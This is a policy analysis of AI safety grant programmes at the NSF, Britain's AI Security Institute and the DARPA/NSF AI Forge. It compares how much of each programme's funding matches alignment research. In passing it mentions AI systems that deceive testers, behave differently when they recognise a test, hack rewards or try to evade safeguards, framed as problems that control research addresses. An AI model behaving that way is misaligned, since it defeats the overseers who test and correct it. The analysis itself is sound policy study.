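NSF funded 11 projects in the first round, two more than it had planned, for $10.9 million. The awards were public by December 12, 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) described the University of Pennsylvania's share. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to act unsafely. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study electricity grids under rare conditions, and a Wisconsin group would build models that can recognise when they face unfamiliar data. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances that generative AI, which produces text or images, will not stray from its intended behaviour.

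The second round went to a similar mixture. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois for work on large language models. Existing safety measures often rely on people to label a model's answers, which is slow and varies between labellers. Zhao and Zhang planned measures that a computer could calculate from the answers themselves to detect when a model contradicts itself or makes things up.

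The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists $1,499,417 for robots that help older people live at home, $583 below the maximum. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes a $400,000 award for combining two ways of training autonomous machines. At Purdue, Tianyi Zhang received a grant to test and repair the software of self-driving cars in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO, an online directory for researchers in computer-controlled physical systems. These four projects are only part of the second round. The three with published amounts total $2.7 million of the roughly $10 million the NSF had planned to spend.

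### A test for dilution

The call for proposals provides a simple test of how much of this money went to alignment researchers' main concerns. A project counts as close to alignment if its public summary mentions either keeping an AI system to the goals or behaviour that people intend, or examining the internal logic of a learned model. The table applies this test to all 11 first-round projects and the four from the second round, and also sorts them by the kind of system they study.

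| System in the public summary | First round | Second round, four projects | Close to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 5 (Princeton, Virginia Tech, Illinois, Virginia, Nebraska) | 3 (Purdue, Georgia Tech, New Hampshire) | 0 |
| Learning methods in general | 4 (Wisconsin, Michigan, two at Pennsylvania) | 0 | 0 |
| Generative AI | 2 (Harvard, UCLA) | 1 (Illinois) | 3 |
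| Total | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Three of the 15 projects (20 per cent) pass, and even that count is generous. The UCLA project passes because its summary mentions aligning AI with human values, but it also covers bias and discrimination. Zhao and Zhang use "alignment safety" to mean fitting a model's answers to what its users want, particularly by avoiding false or misleading statements. Only the Harvard project, whose title refers to the "near and long term", is clearly about much more capable AI. No project clearly passes on interpretability, though Purdue's is borderline because it tests driving software using knowledge of how the parts work inside.

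All 15 projects aim to prevent, detect or rule out unsafe behaviour, as the NSF had asked, so the low count does not mean that winners ignored the call. The agency demanded precise guarantees, which favoured researchers who already knew how to write them. An engineer can state exactly what it means for a drone not to hit the ceiling, but nobody can yet state as exactly what it means for a chatbot to have no hidden goals. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, computer-controlled physical systems or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software does what its designers specified.

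A full foundation grant paid about $267,000 a year, 39 per cent more than the average NSF grant, and mostly attracted people who already studied the safety of machines. Myers's research on NIH grants would have predicted this, because the increase was far short of Myers's fourfold estimate.

Whether this amounts to dilution depends on who had the better claim to the name. Alignment researchers have a weaker claim than Drexler did, because engineers had studied the safety of aircraft and power stations for decades before anyone worried about AI with hidden goals. Some of the engineers' methods may also transfer to alignment research. For example, Princeton's supervisor for robots resembles proposals to have a trusted program watch a more capable AI system and stop it if necessary. The programme shows that the NSF can spend money labelled "AI safety" mostly on other kinds of safety, even with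 the field's largest private funder as a partner. As far as anyone can tell, the programme did not take money or people from alignment research.

This count is crude because it relies on public summaries. Some are a single sentence long, and another reader might sort them differently. Several projects concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Such systems often find ways to collect the reward without doing what their designers wanted, and a team could be working on that problem without mentioning it in its summary. The NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so nobody outside the agency and its partners knows whether alignment researchers applied and were rejected or mostly stayed away, as Larks expected.

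Applicants also borrow a funder's language. The Georgia Tech abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats a 31-word sentence from the call with one word changed. Such borrowing makes abstracts a poor guide to what a grant changed, though it is harmless and doesn't show that the research is old work with a new label.

### A workshop to widen the field

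In February 2025 the grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania. To broaden the programme's scope, the organisers also invited specialists in language models and in machine learning theory, according to the ASSET Center for Trustworthy AI's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*.

The participants did not share a single definition of safety. Some took it to mean that a system stays within set limits, as when a car never exceeds the speed limit. Others took it to mean that a system withstands attacks, or that people can understand its behaviour and limitations. One working group spent its time on attacks and defences, the subject the NSF had excluded in 2023. The group recommended more research on AI agents that use tools, on interpretability as a defence, on groups of AI models that cooperate or compete, and on models that reason at length before answering.

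This list is much closer than the first-round awards to what AI safety researchers outside universities were studying in 2025. Bringing the grantees together with people from other specialities may have done more to interest them in language models than the NSF's call did. But the only evidence for that is a list of recommendations, and the programme had no further money to act on them.

### How much the NSF was already funding

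In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, estimated how much of the NSF's earlier AI research had similar aims. Its researchers searched the computing directorate's awards for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants a year from 2018 to 2022. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded grants that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by main purpose.

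By one estimate, 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money went to "trustworthy AI" in a typical year. Robustness and safety received about 6 per cent, while interpretability and fairness received about 2 per cent each. The share for protecting privacy rose from under 1 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim brought the total to about 18 per cent.

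FAS warned that these figures depend on individual judgements about vague categories. The samples were also small, with fewer than 100 usable grants in each. If the true share were 12 per cent, even a random sample of 100 equal-sized AI grants could easily give a result anywhere from 6 to 18 per cent. FAS saw no clear trend over the five years, but it could have missed a moderate one.

If robustness research kept its 6 per cent share of the computing directorate's AI spending, it received about $20 million of the $342 million spent in 2024. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems supplied $10 million a year, mostly for closely related work. Some of the winners would probably have won ordinary computing grants without it, as researchers in their specialities already did. Interpretability would have received about $7 million at its earlier share. Extra money might have made more difference there, but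 the programme funded little or no interpretability work.

### What became of the grants

Research from the grants is at an early stage. Xiang (2025), in *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, reported progress on making neural networks easier to check by combining small networks into a larger structure and by compressing networks in a trustworthy way. This work addresses the main weakness of formal verification, which becomes impractical as networks grow. The workshop participants acknowledged that strong mathematical limits on the behaviour of large language models are hard to achieve. Xiang's methods may therefore be useful in cars and factory robots for years before anyone can apply them to a leading chatbot, which may never be possible.

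At least one grant continued after the federal terminations of 2025. The Nebraska and Augusta project was due to end in November 2026, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. FindGrants now shows the same abstract under a new award number, with an end date of July 2027. NSF grants often get a new number when the lead researcher moves to another university. That would explain the change, but the listing doesn't include a reason.

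The programme has closed. Its web page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is marked "archived" and lists no successor. When the NSF replaces a call, it usually links to the new one, as it did in *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, an archived call for large computing projects. Zhao and Zhang told Adams that they planned to ask the NSF for further support when their grant ended. Without a new safety competition, they would have to compete against the rest of computing. If the programme's influence on the first-round winners lasts only as long as that of the NIH's targeted grants, it will fade by 2027 or 2028.

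### Three years and ten doublings

Both rounds moved quickly by the standards of federal grants. The first-round award to Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* began on October 1, 2023, seven months after the NSF posted the call, and Augusta's began nine months after the posting. In the second round, the New Hampshire, Purdue and Georgia Tech grants began between seven and a half and eight and a half months after the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, two weeks after the NSF posted the first call. First-round applicants had time to consider GPT-4 in their proposals, but the NSF had already set the rules.

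AI progress has since sped up. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

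If that pace held, the task length would grow four- to sixfold in the seven to nine months between a call and its first grants. A three-year grant awarded today would last for ten doublings, which would turn the 27 hours into about 27,600, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. A student who began a project on today's best model would finish it when models could do on their own what now takes a professional that long. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for three years, and models may improve more slowly at work that is harder to check than software. But even if the doubling time were a year, the length would grow eightfold during the grant.

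Supporters of science agencies can reply that basic research need not keep up with each new model. A proof that a monitoring method catches a given share of errors applies to any system that meets its assumptions, however capable. Students who learn to state and test safety claims can use those skills on future models. Researchers can also change direction mid-grant because they are free to choose their methods. Their workshop report discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released only five weeks before they met.

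The reply works best for research whose assumptions will still hold in a few years. The Harvard project, which seeks general mathematical assurances, fits that description better than a study of one chatbot's mistakes. Verification that works only on small networks is a harder case, because leading models may grow faster than the methods for checking them. In a future call, the NSF could ask applicants which of their results would still hold if AI became a thousand times more capable, and which assumption would be most likely to fail first.

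## Britain's grants directed by a specialist AI institute, 2024–2026

The NSF's first AI safety programme had a private partner that knew alignment research well. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own alignment researchers, who set the questions for its grants, advise applicants and follow the projects. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

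Running a large grant competition takes different skills. Britain's research councils do it routinely, so the Institute used their review system for its first grants. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which supports research by companies, ran the reviews, but the Institute kept the final decision, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). (The Institute changed its name in February 2025.)

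### Twenty small grants for a new field

In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than making the models themselves safer. For example, if a hospital uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, researchers working on model safety would try to stop it inventing symptoms, while those working on systemic safety might look for the best way to catch the errors that remain.

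The programme openly aimed to set a research agenda. In its funding call, *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it wanted to "found a new field of research". It planned to judge the first phase mainly by whether the projects pointed to good subjects for larger grants and whether the grantees developed a shared understanding of the field.

The competition opened on October 15, 2024 and closed six weeks later. Applicants needed only a rough budget. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that over 300 applications arrived, and that more than 150 reviewers from outside the Institute and the councils cut them to a shortlist of 82. The Institute had warned that it might choose part of the shortlist at random, but it is unclear whether it did. A panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged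 the 82 on merit and potential impact, and the Institute picked 20 of them.

The grants were due to start ten weeks after the application deadline, whereas the NSF aims to give applicants a decision within six months. Each grant was small, at up to £200,000 (about $268,000) for a year.

The winners planned to study AI in courts, hospitals, telephone networks and dangerous industries, as well as training for union members and disinformation during emergencies. Only one of the 20, an Oxford project called "AI and Hard Choices", seems clearly close to alignment by the test applied to the NSF's awards. A few others study whether AI agents might compete or collude in ways their designers did not intend. The Institute had deliberately asked for something other than model safety, so this isn't dilution. But almost any study of AI in an important industry could have qualified, so applicants could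 easily have relabelled other work to fit.

### An agenda written for outsiders

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the project's scope with two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to.

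This scope is much narrower than the NSF's. A project on self-driving cars that misread scratched road signs would have trouble qualifying, because such a car has made a mistake but has not tried to do anything dangerous. The boundary is not completely firm, however. The Institute told applicants that work on data privacy and software security was eligible if linked to AI safety and security risks (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

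The AI Security Institute divided its agenda into 11 areas, including cryptography, economics, cognitive science and interpretability, and suggested that readers go straight to their own subject. One of the economics questions builds on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a contractor could do may do best to offer a fixed share of the proceeds, because anything that earns the contractor more then earns the employer more too. The result assumes that the contractor cannot do the employer severe harm. The Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks economists to drop that assumption and look for the best arrangement with an AI system that might cause great harm, when making it safer also makes it less useful.

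The AI Security Institute extends a similar invitation to complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* is about when people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise more capable ones. Mathematicians already have theories of how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with much more.

This is a clever way around the reluctance to change subject that Myers measured at the NIH. The Institute had rewritten part of the alignment problem as economics, so it did not have to pay economists to become computer scientists. It also recruited directly, with Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, inviting users of the proof-checking software Lean to a conference in London. Irving (2025) explained in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that the aim was to get more theorists and software-verification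 experts working on safety, including people new to the subject.

At least one grant went to a pair of economists cited in the Institute's agenda. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study incentives for AI systems and the effects of letting them remember or forget. They might have become interested in AI without the Institute. Restating a problem in a discipline's own terms also makes it easier for researchers to relabel existing work. An economist, for example, could keep the same theory and call the contractor an AI. A reviewer who knows alignment research is better able to notice this than a general panel.

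The agenda also reflects the interests of a small group. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the staff chose areas they thought other safety researchers underrated. Several of the economics questions concern debate, a method Irving helped invent, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. The staff acknowledged that some subjects got more detail because staff members or their collaborators had worked on them. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the result "surprisingly theoretical / broad". If the staff have overrated theory, outside reviewers can do little about it, because they judge only the proposals the agenda attracts.

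### From 800 applications to 60 grants

For the Alignment Project, the Institute handled more of the selection itself. Applicants used the department's own website to describe their project, its results and its budget in no more than 1,200 words. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

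The Institute's researchers, acting as "research sponsors", assessed these short applications for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. An application had to pass on all five. The 101 shortlisted teams then had three or four weeks to develop full proposals with a sponsor's help. Expert reviewers assessed the proposals, and a board made the final decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the final panel, because they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

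The Institute had its greatest influence at the first stage of selection, when its staff rejected seven in eight applicants. Most of those who passed that stage won a grant. In the earlier programme, outside reviewers screened applicants first and the Institute made the final decision.

| | Systemic Safety | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (27%) | 101 (13%) |
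| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all applications funded | under 7% | under 8% |
| Share of shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |
| Total | £4 million | £27 million |
| Average award | up to £200,000 | about £450,000 |
| Usual length | 1 year | 6 months to 2 years |

Both averages are uncertain. The £4 million is the government's allocation for the first phase of Systemic Safety, according to techUK's *UK Launches £200,000 Grants for Systemic AI Safety* (2024). It would fund exactly 20 grants of the maximum size, so the true average may be lower. For the Alignment Project, the Institute has described the £27 million both as money available and as money awarded. That total may include up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. If it does, and the researchers use them all, the average cash award is about £367,000.

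Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and the Institute planned to announce the shortlist a week later, so staff would have to read about 160 applications per working day. A specialist can quickly reject a proposal that has nothing to do with alignment, but ranking the serious ones is much harder because even safety researchers rarely agree about them. Luck probably decided many places on the shortlist. The Institute planned to make its final decisions by November 19, and the government announced the awards in February 2026.

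The money does not explain why so many people applied. With a 7.5 per cent chance of winning £450,000, the average application had an expected value of about $45,000, less than half that of the average NSF proposal. But the first application was only 1,200 words, which take far less time to write than a federal proposal, and only shortlisted teams had to write more. Some applicants presumably already worked on alignment.

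The Institute described three winning projects to show the range. Besides the economists, it chose LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In the third project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a way to train AI with more predictable results. They will examine whether this helps to steer a model towards aligned behaviour and whether it improves performance. Even a specialist funder therefore pays for some research that could make AI more capable.

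### Paid for by the companies under test

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon support the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's computing credits could be worth almost as much. The other backers include charities, investors, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

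The Institute also tests leading AI models before their release, so it examines the products of some of its own partners. These companies' contributions go to outside researchers, which makes the conflict of interest less serious than if they funded the Institute's own work. But the Institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with any company whose money it wants for next year's grants. The sums are also growing. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British programme on biological threats.

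OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only let the Institute fund more of the projects it had already vetted. This is believable because full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

Anthropic and Amazon joined at the launch, when the rules gave backers more discretion. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". It isn't clear whether any company did so. The NSF gave its private partners no such power in 2023.

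Other safeguards are also loose. The Institute told applicants that it would "consider" conflicts of interest, but did not say what would disqualify a reviewer. It planned to decide any limits on publishing results case by case, depending on the funder. Researchers own their inventions, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence that it can pass on to others, potentially including the companies.

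The advisory board also has links to both donors and winners. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero. The board guides the fund's direction, and there is no sign that either man helped choose the grants. It would be hard to assemble a board of leading AI researchers with no such ties.

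Companies might influence the field more through the kind of research they support than by interfering with particular grants. OpenAI wrote that companies are uniquely placed to do work that requires the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders could usefully explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This is sensible, and it fits an agenda the Institute had published before OpenAI joined. But a theorem about debate won't embarrass a company the way an independent study of hidden goals in OpenAI's latest model might. If outsiders did only theory, the public would still depend on the companies and a few government testers for evidence about the models people use. The Institute could reassure critics by publishing any scores that companies gave to applicants.

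### The round that did not open

In February 2026 the government and the Institute promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. The Institute now says on the programme's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The notice does not include a reason. A general shortage of money seems unlikely, because in October the government promised the Institute an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A shortage of staff time is more plausible. The Institute told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsors, which would mean 720 calls a year for 60 projects. Its priorities may also have changed after AI models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. And Irving, whose ideas had shaped the agenda, now leads Resolution.

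Something similar may have happened to Systemic Safety. Its first phase had used less than half of the £8.5 million, and the Institute had planned a second with larger grants. But the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, a page from 2025, has no details of it and instead promotes a new Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for AI security research. The Institute later encouraged unsuccessful applicants to both programmes to try the Alignment Project. Each new fund had its own rules and priorities, so researchers could not easily plan from one to the next.

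The gap matters most to the people the Institute worked hardest to attract. It told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals for a later round, and about 740 are still waiting for one, including 41 teams that had spent weeks improving their plans with the Institute's researchers. An economist who won a one-year grant may finish in early 2027 with no obvious way to continue, and could return to ordinary economics.

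Short grants are also a poor way to train people. Most of the Institute's grants last two years or less, and it would pay doctoral students to work on a project but not for a full four-year doctorate. When applicants complained that they couldn't hire anyone within two weeks of signing an agreement, the Institute let them include time for recruitment in their timetables. A science agency's three-year grant suits a student much better, although the NSF's AI safety programme ended after two rounds.

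Canada, by contrast, divides the work between two organisations. When it set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, the government put CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, in charge of research that scientists propose themselves, and gave government-directed projects to a federal laboratory organisation. The Canadian institute and CIFAR also support the Alignment Project. The institute's C$50 million budget must cover all its work, but it lasts five years, so researchers there have more reason to expect another call for proposals.

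## AI Forge and the condition of the National Science Foundation, 2025–2026

The United States has also tried sharing the work between agencies. In AI Forge, DARPA and the NSF jointly fund university research on making AI reliable enough for national security. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute.

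The programme goes back to one line in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*, called for a DARPA-led programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack. "Control" has more than one meaning in the programme.

The agencies held a workshop in January 2026 and announced the programme on June 1, with a list of 15 research challenges, five in each area (DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026)). Universities had three weeks to describe what they could contribute, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

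Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the forum through which universities apply. GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website, describes the process on its page *About AI Forge*. In each round, a university may submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. A Governing Council picks teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. New rounds are expected to open about every six months.

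According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the agency expected to make "several" awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. It capped first-round awards at $1.5 million each. Ten awards of that size would cost $15 million a year, 50% more than the NSF's earlier AI safety programme.

According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round had closed by August, and the forum had 129 member institutions but no active projects. The organisers have since revised the list of challenges and promised a new schedule for October 23. DARPA and the NSF do not seem to have named any winners by early December, so we can judge the programme's design but not its research.

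### Who chose the questions

Eight leading AI companies attended the January workshop, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides by DARPA's programme manager (Marge, 2026), lists only two other attendees, the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. DARPA also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the AI Action Plan.

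None of these accounts mentions a university, and the NSF credits the challenges to "experts across industry and government". Academic researchers apparently had no seats of their own, though a professor may have attended as an adviser, and the NSF employs many scientists on leave from universities. Universities joined in June, when DARPA asked them to rank the three research areas by interest. Their answers may have influenced the revised list, but the agencies have not explained how they made the changes.

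In AI Forge, the companies that make the technology and the agencies that want to use it wrote the questions, and scientists were invited to answer them. Roco, by contrast, built the nanotechnology programme from what scientists were already doing. AI Forge's approach should make it harder for professors to steer the programme towards their existing work, but it also makes the programme less likely to include questions that those companies and agencies would prefer to avoid.

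One example is the challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps adapting to new data after its release. Attackers could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data. The June report nevertheless "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and calls for ways to make it secure. A team that wanted to study whether the benefits outweigh the risks would have to find funding elsewhere.

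The companies also have a continuing role as the programme's scientific advisory board, according to Marge's slides. On its programme page, DARPA tells companies that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". They would therefore help design the methods the government uses to check their own products. Companies that backed the British institute's alignment grants had a similar conflict of interest, but they joined after its staff had written the research agenda.

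The companies are still worth involving, because their researchers know which problems appear in the most advanced models and can warn a professor who is about to spend a year on one they have already solved. They are also the people who would have to adopt any method that worked. The published material does not make clear how much say the companies have over which projects win. Publishing their advice on each proposal would show whether they steer money away from awkward subjects.

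The NSF's influence is harder to see. Marge lists it as co-leader of the programme, with DARPA as leader. But the Governing Council, rather than a merit review panel, makes the choices, and 11 of the 13 government sponsors on the forum's website are defence or intelligence bodies. The NSF takes part through its technology directorate, whose job is to strengthen American competitiveness. The directorate's head, Erwin Gianchandani, said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". In 2023 the NSF had refused to fund proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving a system's general performance.

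AI Forge is therefore mostly run by programme managers, with a science agency in a secondary role. Its success would not be evidence that ordinary NSF review suits AI safety, and critics of the NSF could not put much of the blame for a failure on peer reviewers.

### What the three names cover

The names of the research areas are familiar to AI safety researchers, but DARPA defines two of them more broadly.

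DARPA uses "interpretability" for anything that makes an AI system's behaviour, decisions or effects understandable to people, not just for the study of a model's inner workings. One of the five interpretability challenges is to explain failures "without access to model internals". Another is to check the results of AI systems that do scientific research, which has little to do with looking inside a model.

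The difference is bigger for "control". Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research popularised the term in 2023 for safeguards that should work even if an AI system is trying to get around them. In this sense, control is what developers fall back on if alignment fails. The British institute's two questions separate alignment and control in the same way. DARPA defines control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is much closer to what safety researchers call alignment. However, one of the control challenges in the same DARPA report assumes that the AI agent may be untrustworthy, as Redwood's researchers do.

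Checking the agenda for work on intended goals or a model's internal logic, as this report did earlier with the NSF's awards, can give a rough idea of how much of it matches alignment researchers' main concerns.

| Area | DARPA's meaning | Usual meaning in AI safety research | Close to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making a system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable | Working out what happens inside a model | 2 of 5 |
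| Control | Making systems reliably carry out human intent | Preventing harm even if a system tries to cause it | 4 of 5 |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding deliberate attack | Much the same, with more attention to misuse of chatbots | 0 of 5 |

Six of AI Forge's 15 challenges pass, compared with three of the 15 NSF projects. Two more challenges, on generating explanations automatically and tracing where the parts of an AI system came from, are borderline. The comparison favors AI Forge because it sets proposed challenges against funded projects. The NSF's 2023 call also described the alignment problem, but most of the money went to robots, vehicles and general learning methods. Someone who has spent ten years protecting image software from attack could apply to AI Forge's robustness challenges with few changes.

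Even so, AI Forge differs from the nanotechnology programme. The official definition of nanotechnology was broad enough to include Drexler's machines, but the programme's early plans barely mentioned them. The AI Forge report discusses AI systems that learn the wrong goals, deceive their testers, and behave differently when they recognise a test. Alignment researchers study these same problems, and the report often uses their vocabulary, so a team that studies them would not have to disguise its work.

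The question of whose intentions count may get lost. The report alternates between "human intent" and "operator intent". A surveillance system that did exactly what its operators wanted would succeed by this standard, however it treated the people it watched. Many alignment researchers also define their goal as making AI do what its makers or users intend, so DARPA has not distorted the idea. But a civilian agency would have more reason to consider how AI treats everyone else.

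*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related criticism of military AI in general. It argues that governments' current way of judging the risks of AI models for national security is heading for a "race to the bottom", in which the military gets AI sooner by accepting lower safety standards. It argues that military AI should meet the same established limits on risk as other safety-critical systems. AI Forge could help with this, since two of its challenges ask for tests good enough to inform decisions about whether to deploy a system. It could also hinder this if officials took a funded research project as a sign that the problem was under control. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research will "accelerate the adoption of AI innovations", which gives its managers a reason to prefer results that allow a system to be deployed.

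### What AI Forge offers researchers

The best argument for AI Forge is that ordinary NSF grants do not pay for enough computing power to study the most advanced models. The forum aims to provide what NSF calls "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise". Teams estimate and justify the computing they need but leave its cost out of their main budget, and the organisers have set no fixed computing limit for each project (GovSignals). A winner could therefore spend the whole $1.5 million on people, travel and overheads. That sum is nearly eight times what an average NSF grant pays in a year.

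The low odds of winning make the offer less attractive. If all 129 institutions applied in a round and five won, each university would have a 4 per cent chance of winning $1.5 million. Its proposal would have an expected value of about $58,000, a little over half that of an average NSF proposal. Each university can submit only one proposal, so professors at a large university would first have to compete with one another. By Myers's reasoning, AI Forge will probably not draw many people from distant fields, although a five-page proposal takes much less effort than an ordinary federal application.

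Speed is another advantage, because a team that finishes within a year has a better chance of studying something that still matters. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about tenfold during a 12-month project and a thousandfold during a three-year NSF grant. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of winning one and, if not, what had delayed them.

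The organisers also plan to revise the challenges every six months, which is faster than any science agency normally changes its priorities. After the first revision, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of the original 15. The problem of checking AI-generated science has moved from interpretability to a new fourth area, "AI assurance", which is about justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The control area has a new challenge on AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most urgent problems, because such systems could speed up the development of more capable AI.

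However, frequent revision of the list makes it harder for researchers to plan. A team that loses may reapply only if its idea fits the new list, which has already dropped its separate entries for corrupted training data and continual learning. Those subjects may survive inside broader challenges, but a professor cannot be sure of that when deciding whether to take on a doctoral student. AI Forge's awards also last only 12 months, so, like the British grants, they are too short to fund a doctorate.

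It also allows only US citizens and permanent residents to lead or co-lead a project. All participants who are not US citizens, including permanent residents, need approval before the pitch stage. These rules are a serious limitation in American computer science, where many doctoral students come from abroad. However, the organisers expect teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so that researchers anywhere can use them.

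Some safety researchers had been asking for something like this. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about hidden flaws and loyalties that people might plant in AI models, recommends three programmes at DARPA and similar agencies, one to detect tampering in models, one to protect the computers that train and run advanced AI, and one to develop AI control. AI Forge's first list clearly covers two of the three. The paper also suggests letting programme managers work one or two days a week, because many of the best researchers cannot leave their jobs. This could ease the shortage of people who can judge safety proposals, but part-time managers from AI companies would bring conflicts of interest.

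*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, calls the programme a "crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. Others in the field object to military funding on principle. Supporters answer that armed forces will use advanced AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so staying away would only make military systems less safe. This argument is persuasive for work that prevents accidents, but less so for work that mainly makes weapons more useful.

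### The money the NSF did not spend

AI Forge will make only a few grants a year. Anyone who wants the NSF to support AI safety on a larger scale has to consider the condition of the agency, which did badly in fiscal 2026.

AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports figures compiled by Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants:

| Fiscal year | Research money committed | Awards |
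|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not given | 10,937 |
| 2025 | $8.3 billion | 8,647 |
| 2026 | $6.4 billion | 6,218 |

The number of awards fell by 28 per cent in one year and by 43 per cent in two. Between 2025 and 2026 it fell by 2,429, about 70 times the number of awards a $20 million safety programme would make at the average award size.

Congress had given the NSF more than twice what the White House requested, and the agency finished the year with over $1 billion unspent, so Congress did not cause the fall. The *New York Times* put the unspent amount at $1.4 billion, while the White House had anticipated $1.7 billion in an August budget document.

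The NSF can still spend the money, because it has two years to use its research funds. A spokesperson said the agency had kept it for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". *Nature* had reported earlier that the NSF was holding back about $1 billion for a White House programme called the Grand Research Challenges. But a delay still does damage, because a professor who expected a grant in 2026 may have turned away a student who will not apply again in 2027.

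In July, members of Congress asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants. He said he was not aware of the details and that the NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). At the same hearing, he promised $5 billion from the NSF, NASA and other agencies for using AI to do science. The money is not for studying AI's dangers, and it is 250 times the size of a $20 million safety programme.

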